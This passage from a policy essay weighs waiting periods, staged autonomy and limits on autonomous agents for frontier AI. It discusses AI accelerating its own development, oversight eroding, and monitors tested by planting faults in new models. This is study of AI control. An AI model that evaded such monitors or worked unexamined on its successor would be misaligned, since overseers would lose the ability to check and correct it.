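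A wait of 60 to 90 days is within the range of the other fields, while 14 days is shorter than any of them. The bigger difference is that a waiting period ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned, whereas Orbital Express and the acne pilot needed good results before the next step. Amodei's other proposals would partly address this. As Parekh summarises them, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and government or licensed testers could block both internal training and releases.

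Recent investigations suggest that 14 days would often be too short. UK AISI reported its incident on 4 August 2026, and both UK AISI and Anthropic published their analyses of the model's behaviour 80 days later, on 23 October. Even with a 60-day wait, a problem found on the first day might still be unexplained at the end. Testers could block a model before they fully understood the problem, but then the block, rather than the waiting period, would protect people.

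The wait would probably slow AI progress by months rather than years. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecast, but the same reasoning would apply in most forecasts.

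Whether that counts against the proposal depends on its purpose. In the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Gould and Bostock note that he spoke of gaining "an extra year or two". Neither wait is nearly that long. Amodei also describes the wait as "a control rod" that keeps AI from speeding up its own development out of control. Even a short wait serves this purpose, because it stops a new model from starting work on its successor before anyone has examined it.

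### Stages, a ceiling or a stop

Supporters of staged autonomy can accept most of the doubts about the six premises. Companies are already giving agents more authority, and users approve requests so routinely that asking every time offers little protection. Stages at least require someone to state the evidence, and they keep the first mistakes small. The case for stages is strongest where a task is narrow, people can check the results, and mistakes are easy to undo. Amodei, who rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, wants something like stages for whole models. Under the fifth principle in the November essay, companies could not train or deploy a more capable model without matching gains in safety and security.

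Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risk to people grows as users give up more control, and that nobody should build agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set. One of their examples is a false warning of a Soviet missile attack in 1980, which people recognised as an error by checking other sources. This example supports keeping a person in charge of irreversible decisions when that person has time and separate information.

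The F-16's collision-avoidance system is a counterexample from aviation, since it saves pilots by acting without permission. But it does one thing for a few seconds, and Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with agents that could do almost anything. A more practical difficulty with their proposal is deciding where to set the ceiling on autonomy. Claude Code's auto mode already lets it write and run code without a person's approval. A rule that requires "human control" would do little if a company could satisfy it by having people approve actions without reading them.

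Others doubt that oversight can keep up at all. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. They expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless people intervened effectively, so better tools could still reverse the trend. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks there is no time for that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop instead of slowing down a little.

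One can share much of this pessimism and still support the proposed rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", but agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm.

Those who favor slowing and those who favor stopping disagree largely about whether oversight tools will improve faster than models become harder to oversee. Operators of rovers and aircraft generally understood their machines better with each step, so they had stronger evidence for each decision than for the last. If AI models keep getting harder to monitor, developers will grant the most authority when they have the weakest evidence. They could check for this by planting the same kinds of fault in each new model. If their monitors caught fewer faults than before,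 they could refuse to grant more authority.
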